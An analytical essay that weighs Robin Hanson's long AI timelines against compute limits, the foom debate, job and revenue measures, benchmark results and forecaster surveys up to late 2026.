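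No one could build such a computer. At room temperature, physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth would supply enough for about 10^55 erasures. Xu and Shulman knew that their extrapolation exceeded physical limits. They argued that evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation and no understanding, so a forecast that implies a need for 10^76 operations must be wrong somewhere. They applied the same calculation to the 142 years from the eight veterans and got 10^43 operations. They considered this figure more arguable but still extremely high, because it is about as much as evolution used and human designers should need less.

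The comparison with evolution could mislead if evolution was very lucky. Any species able to ask how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did, however unlikely that was. Xu and Shulman doubted that luck makes intelligence look much easier to produce than it is, partly because different animal lineages have independently evolved similar abilities.

They concluded that the last few multiplications of computing power bring much more of the progress researchers perceive than the early ones do. Their example is the chimpanzee, which appeared after more than 99% of evolution's time had passed and whose brain has more than a tenth as much tissue as a human's. Yet few researchers would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was 90% of the way to human level.

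This is a strong objection to extrapolating from the 5% figure to a timeline of centuries, but it doesn't establish when human-level AI will arrive. Later progress depends on inputs continuing to grow, and for several years spending had raised the computing power of the largest training runs about tenfold a year. Xu and Shulman noted that this growth could not last for thirty years, which also makes the shorter extrapolations from the 2016 survey less reliable.

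### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Hanson did not respond to a draft that Xu sent him. A defender could say that the 10^53 figure is irrelevant because researchers wouldn't know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited computing power. Progress would then depend on how quickly they find the missing ideas. Muehlhauser reported in 2016 that most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle. One illustration was that computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain for some time, but nobody could build a tiny robot that survived outdoors and found its own energy.

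Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he has argued that better hardware drives better algorithms. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, he noted that the two had improved at roughly the same rate, even though large companies improve hardware through coordinated research while scattered individuals improve algorithms. He thought the most plausible explanation was that there are always plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, but researchers need better hardware to explore them. He later added that people might already know of better algorithms that only work on larger machines. McCluskey gave less than even odds that Hanson was right about this, since a common cause could be driving progress in both hardware and algorithms.

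Later evidence mostly supports Hanson. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from small models and found that together these had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. Much larger gains came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It needed about an eighth of the older design's computation to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. The transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both help more as computing power grows. The experiments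 used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolations.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives an example of an idea that became important only after hardware improved. In 2019 researchers introduced multi-query attention, which saves memory, and tested it mainly on small models, where it made little difference. It became important once models were large enough to run short of memory. Testing new ideas also takes more hardware than it used to. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), the hardware capacity used to develop new algorithms has been growing about 2.1-fold a year, while computing power per dollar has grown only 1.3-fold. The growth in capacity may partly reflect researchers using whatever machines they have.

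AI researchers also rate hardware highly. In the 2016 survey, they estimated how much less progress AI would have made in the previous decade if the cost of computing had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold. The median answer was 50% less, the same as if algorithms had improved half as much. They estimated that halving the number of researchers would have reduced progress by only 30%. In 2023, researchers rated falling computing costs as the most important of the five inputs they considered.

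If Hanson is right that hardware progress drives algorithmic progress, then another 372 years of progress at the old pace would need something like the impossible computer. He could avoid this conclusion by giving up that view, but he also uses it to argue that AI progress will slow when hardware progress does, and that self-improving algorithms are unlikely to make huge gains.

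## The dispute over what to measure, and the record to 2026

Hanson has spent years debating people who expect AI to arrive sooner than he does, or more suddenly. These views are separate, since human-level AI could come within ten years through small, steady gains, or in two centuries through one unexpected leap.

### One large jump or many small ones

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how suddenly AI would advance, on the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign itself would use each improvement to find the next, so a single project could go from modest ability to far more than human ability before anyone else caught up. The two men called this event "foom". Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later published the exchange as a book.

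Hanson objected that this scenario requires progress to be unusually lumpy, with most of it coming in a few large jumps. If a handful of insights separate a weak AI from a powerful one, one team might find them all. But if the difference is thousands of tools, each useful for particular tasks, a team will have to get most of them from the rest of the economy, and its rivals can do the same.

Hanson described his evidence to AI Impacts in 2019. In every academic field, the most-cited papers receive only a small fraction of all citations. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. Large ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work. He accepted that AlphaGo was a jump, but he thought similar jumps had occurred in computing throughout the previous seventy years.

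Lumpiness also affects dates, because it determines the chance of an early arrival. Hanson took an average wait of two centuries as an example. If a single discovery could bring human-level AI at any time, the chance is about 1 in 200 each year, which adds up to 14% over thirty years. If it takes many small advances, good and bad luck average out, so the wait will be perhaps 10% longer or shorter than two centuries, and the chance of arrival within thirty years is close to zero. Hanson thought AI progress was mostly gradual and put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several.

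He also said he might change his mind if shown examples of single innovations that had greatly improved a system's performance. The transformer is a good candidate, since it and one other change account for most of the algorithmic gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. But its advantage grew gradually as models became larger, and all the leading companies adopted it, so it did not put one project far ahead.

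The record since 2019 mostly supports Hanson's view that AI progress would be smooth rather than sudden. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the coding tasks a model can do reliably, based on how long they take a skilled person. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) added new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to the data, and they continued a trend that began in 2024. But Kokotajlo estimated that the length was doubling every four months. Hanson used smooth progress to argue against an early arrival of advanced AI, and that argument fails if smooth progress is this fast.

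### A median date of 2150

Hanson gave his best-known date in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, where he put even odds on artificial general intelligence by about 2150. The editors had defined it as a machine that matches or exceeds most people in every intellectual domain. The article is undated, but Hanson described GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as the demonstrations then in the news, so he probably wrote it in 2022 or early 2023. He was "pretty sure" that such a machine would not arrive within thirty years (before about 2052) and offered to bet on it, without naming stakes.

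The survey's median was 2392, more than two centuries after Hanson's 2150. Part of the difference is that Hanson's date also covers emulations, which he expected within about a century. But he thought emulations were only slightly more likely than AI built on language models to come first. If he had still expected conventional AI to take two to four centuries, he would have thought emulations much more likely to come first, so he had probably shortened that estimate too.

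Hanson gave two reasons for expecting a long wait. The first was that every decade since 1950 had produced impressive demonstrations. He attributed this pattern partly to introspection, since our minds feel simple to us and we therefore underestimate what a machine still lacks. The second was that AI earns little income. He ranked human workers first by income, followed at wide intervals by machines, then computers, and AI last. Hanson wrote that AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly, and that the time to worry about displacement is when it becomes high. An advantage of this measure is that a demonstration doesn't raise it until somebody pays for the result.

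Hanson still expects fast change once human-level AI exists, because factories could then make workers, as in his em economy, and output could double every few months. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes another of his summaries, in which he places the transition "sometime in the next few centuries" and expects it to last about a decade. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, a podcast interview, he put the chance of a fast takeoff ending the world at below 1%. That estimate concerns how sudden the change would be and what would follow, so someone with a much shorter timeline could accept it.

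### Whether innovation stops first

In about 2023 Hanson added a reason why AI might take even longer. His blog post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* claims that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. Birth rates are falling, and he expected the population to peak in about thirty years. The economy would then shrink, and innovation would nearly stop until fertility recovered, perhaps many centuries later.

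He estimated how much innovation remains with a simple model. The economy doubles every *D* years until the peak and halves every *H* years after it. A shrinking economy produces a finite total, however long it lasts, so Hanson asked how many years a growing economy would need to produce as much. If output at the peak is one unit a year, the shrinking economy produces *H*/ln 2 units in all. The growing one produces (*D*/ln 2)(2^(*T*/*D*) − 1) units in *T* years. Setting the two totals equal gives:

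*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*)

Hanson used a doubling time of 24 years, the average since 1980. An average of about 1.5 children per woman halves the population every 60 years, which makes *T* about 43. Adding the thirty years of growth before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. Halving times of 30 and 120 years give totals of 58 and 92 years. Hanson concluded that reaching human-level AI by this deadline would be "quite a challenge".

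This argument fits badly with his median of 2150, which was more than 120 years away. If at most 92 years' worth of innovation remains, that median requires roughly even odds that AI arrives before the pause. Otherwise the median moves centuries later. The model also ties AI to the whole economy, although spending on AI has grown much faster than the economy and could keep rising for some time after the population peaks.

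Hanson gave no new date in his comments from early 2026. When a reader of his blog objected that emulations were very far off, he answered that he had made no claim there about when they would be feasible or when AI would reach human level. He told another reader that AI's main effect is that it "might make some things happen sooner".

### Jobs or abilities

In 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the danger of AI causing human extinction. Hanson said that human-level AI could take another hundred years, judging by how slowly AI was taking over jobs and the income from them. Shapira preferred to track how many kinds of task AI can do and how well it does them. He argued that self-driving cars had put few drivers out of work but could already drive in the San Francisco Bay Area about ten times more safely than a person.

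Measuring AI progress by the jobs it replaces keeps a forecaster from reading too much into a demonstration like AlphaGo, since an employer who replaces a worker quickly finds out whether the machine can handle the variety of real tasks. But employers take time to adopt new machines, so this measure can lag behind AI's ability. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander distinguished AI's ability from its spread through the economy, and thought superhuman AI would probably exist before AI of roughly human ability had finished spreading.

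Shapira mainly worried that jobs data would give too little warning. He compared people to tigers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. A tiger that noticed the human economy speeding up would have had decades to respond, but a species needs hundreds of thousands of years to evolve. Hanson thought people would have time to adjust once job losses began to accelerate. Their disagreement was partly about the nature of intelligence, which Shapira regards as a single quantity that one machine could have in enormous amounts. Hanson attributes human success more to culture, which lets people accumulate and spread innovations.

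By Hanson's measure, little had happened by late 2026. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, told a conference at SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, that unemployment was rising in the occupations most exposed to AI, but much more slowly than in other occupations. Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson as seeing "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", though he expected an effect on entry-level jobs.

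Such figures may be a weaker guide to AI's ability than Hanson assumed when he expected employers to use computers wherever they are cheaper. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI could take over many tasks within jobs without taking over the jobs themselves. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, describes a stronger claim, that most jobs are not important enough to be worth automating. If that is right, employment could look fairly normal even after human-level AI arrived, and Hanson's measure would not show when it had arrived.

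### The survey's rates, continued to 2026

The survey gives a more direct test. If each subfield had kept the pace its expert reported, it would have reached these levels by 2026.

| Subfield | Expert and year | Share covered when asked | Share by 2026 at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 8.5% |
| Language | Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 15% |
| Language | Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 33% |
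| Robotics | Legault, 2016 | 5% | 7.5% |
| Robotic grasping | Dollar, 2014 | Less than 1% | Less than 1.6% |

The language projections are clearly too low. Language models in 2026 translate, summarise, answer questions and hold conversations on almost any subject, which covers most of what the field was trying to do in the 1990s. They also present falsehoods as fact. Nobody can say exactly how much of the distance remains, but it is hard to think of a reasonable scale on which they have covered only a third of it.

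The nearest tests of analogical reasoning are the ARC-AGI puzzles. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

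ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive worlds that the solver has to explore without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all of the worlds, and leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A benchmark score doesn't measure how much of the distance to human-level ability a system has covered, and puzzles of this kind test only part of what Mitchell studied. Even so, systems that had covered 8.5% of that distance would be unlikely to score this well.

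Nobody on Hanson's list rated mathematics, but a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers covered it. The median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that September, though formal validation could take several years. He added that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

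Robotic hands have advanced much less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), a debate published at the end of November, the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that AI would fold laundry at roughly human speed by the following year, so he does not think robots can do it yet. His prediction still implies much faster progress than Dollar's figure, which would leave more than 98% of the distance to cover. Slow progress in grasping also matters less for matching humans at mental work than for replacing cooks or electricians.

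The survey's rates of progress therefore proved too slow for language and very probably for analogy, while robotics remains behind. Hanson could answer that human-level AI requires progress in most subfields, so rapid progress in a few does not bring it close. But his respondents had treated the subfields as separate, each with its own rate, whereas language models have advanced in several at once.

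### AI's share of world income

AI income, Hanson's measure, is low but growing fast. Todd put Anthropic's revenue in September 2026 at about $65 billion a year. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put OpenAI's at about $50 billion at the end of November. The two total about $115 billion, or roughly 0.1% of world output of about $120 trillion. Other companies also sell AI, so the true share is somewhat higher, but Hanson is right that it is tiny.

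This share is no longer rising slowly, though. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reported that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue grew about ninefold in 2025 and then tripled in a single quarter of 2026. World output grows by only a few percent a year, so the two companies' combined share of it has roughly tripled or more in a year.

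Workers receive about half of world income. For AI to earn that much, its share would have to rise about 500-fold, and how long that would take depends heavily on the growth rate.

| Yearly growth in AI's share | Years to reach half of world income |
|---|---|
| Threefold | 6 |
| Twofold | 9 |
| 20% | 34 |
| 5% | 127 |

Hanson's date of 2150 corresponds to growth of about 5% a year from now on. The current rate can't last, and Fortune reported that OpenAI's revenue had been roughly flat for two months. But growth would have to fall very far, and soon, for 2150 to be the natural extrapolation. AI prices also fall quickly, so AI could do a large share of the world's work while earning a small share of its income, which weakens the calculation in every row of the table.

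Forecasters with short timelines have begun using revenue as well. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added it to their methods for predicting when AI will automate coding. They wanted alternatives to METR's task lengths because nobody knows what length would correspond to full automation. Their timelines became slightly shorter. Hanson had drawn the opposite conclusion from AI's revenue, mainly because he looked at its level and at a period when it grew slowly.

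### What forecasters expect now

Hanson's thirty-year bet now conflicts with the median forecast of an outside panel. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when they expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

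Both dates fall just within Hanson's thirty years, even though the milestone is more demanding than human-level AI. But the assumption that it happens this century makes the dates earlier, because it rules out much later ones, including Hanson's 2150.

AI researchers who follow the subject closely often give earlier dates, usually for different milestones. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. By November he expected superintelligence the following year. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, and he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%. Mowshowitz (2026) collected several other forecasts that had recently moved earlier in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including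 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's expectation of superintelligence by 2030.

These dates are hard to compare. Cotra (2026) warned in *Six milestones for AI automation* that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Tripling a three-year forecast would make it nine years, which is still far short of Hanson's century.

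Todd checked forecasts against the previous eighteen months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it, superforecasters and the public most of all. Experts did better. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, as things they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, and they had $100 billion by July.

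Todd's forecasts were also too slow. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. He had given only a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He identified one mistake as expecting scores to rise by equal amounts. On a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, so slow early gains can come just before rapid ones. The survey's linear extrapolation has the same weakness.

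Eighteen months is a short time to judge forecasts that run to 2050, and several of these errors concern benchmarks rather than whole occupations. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.
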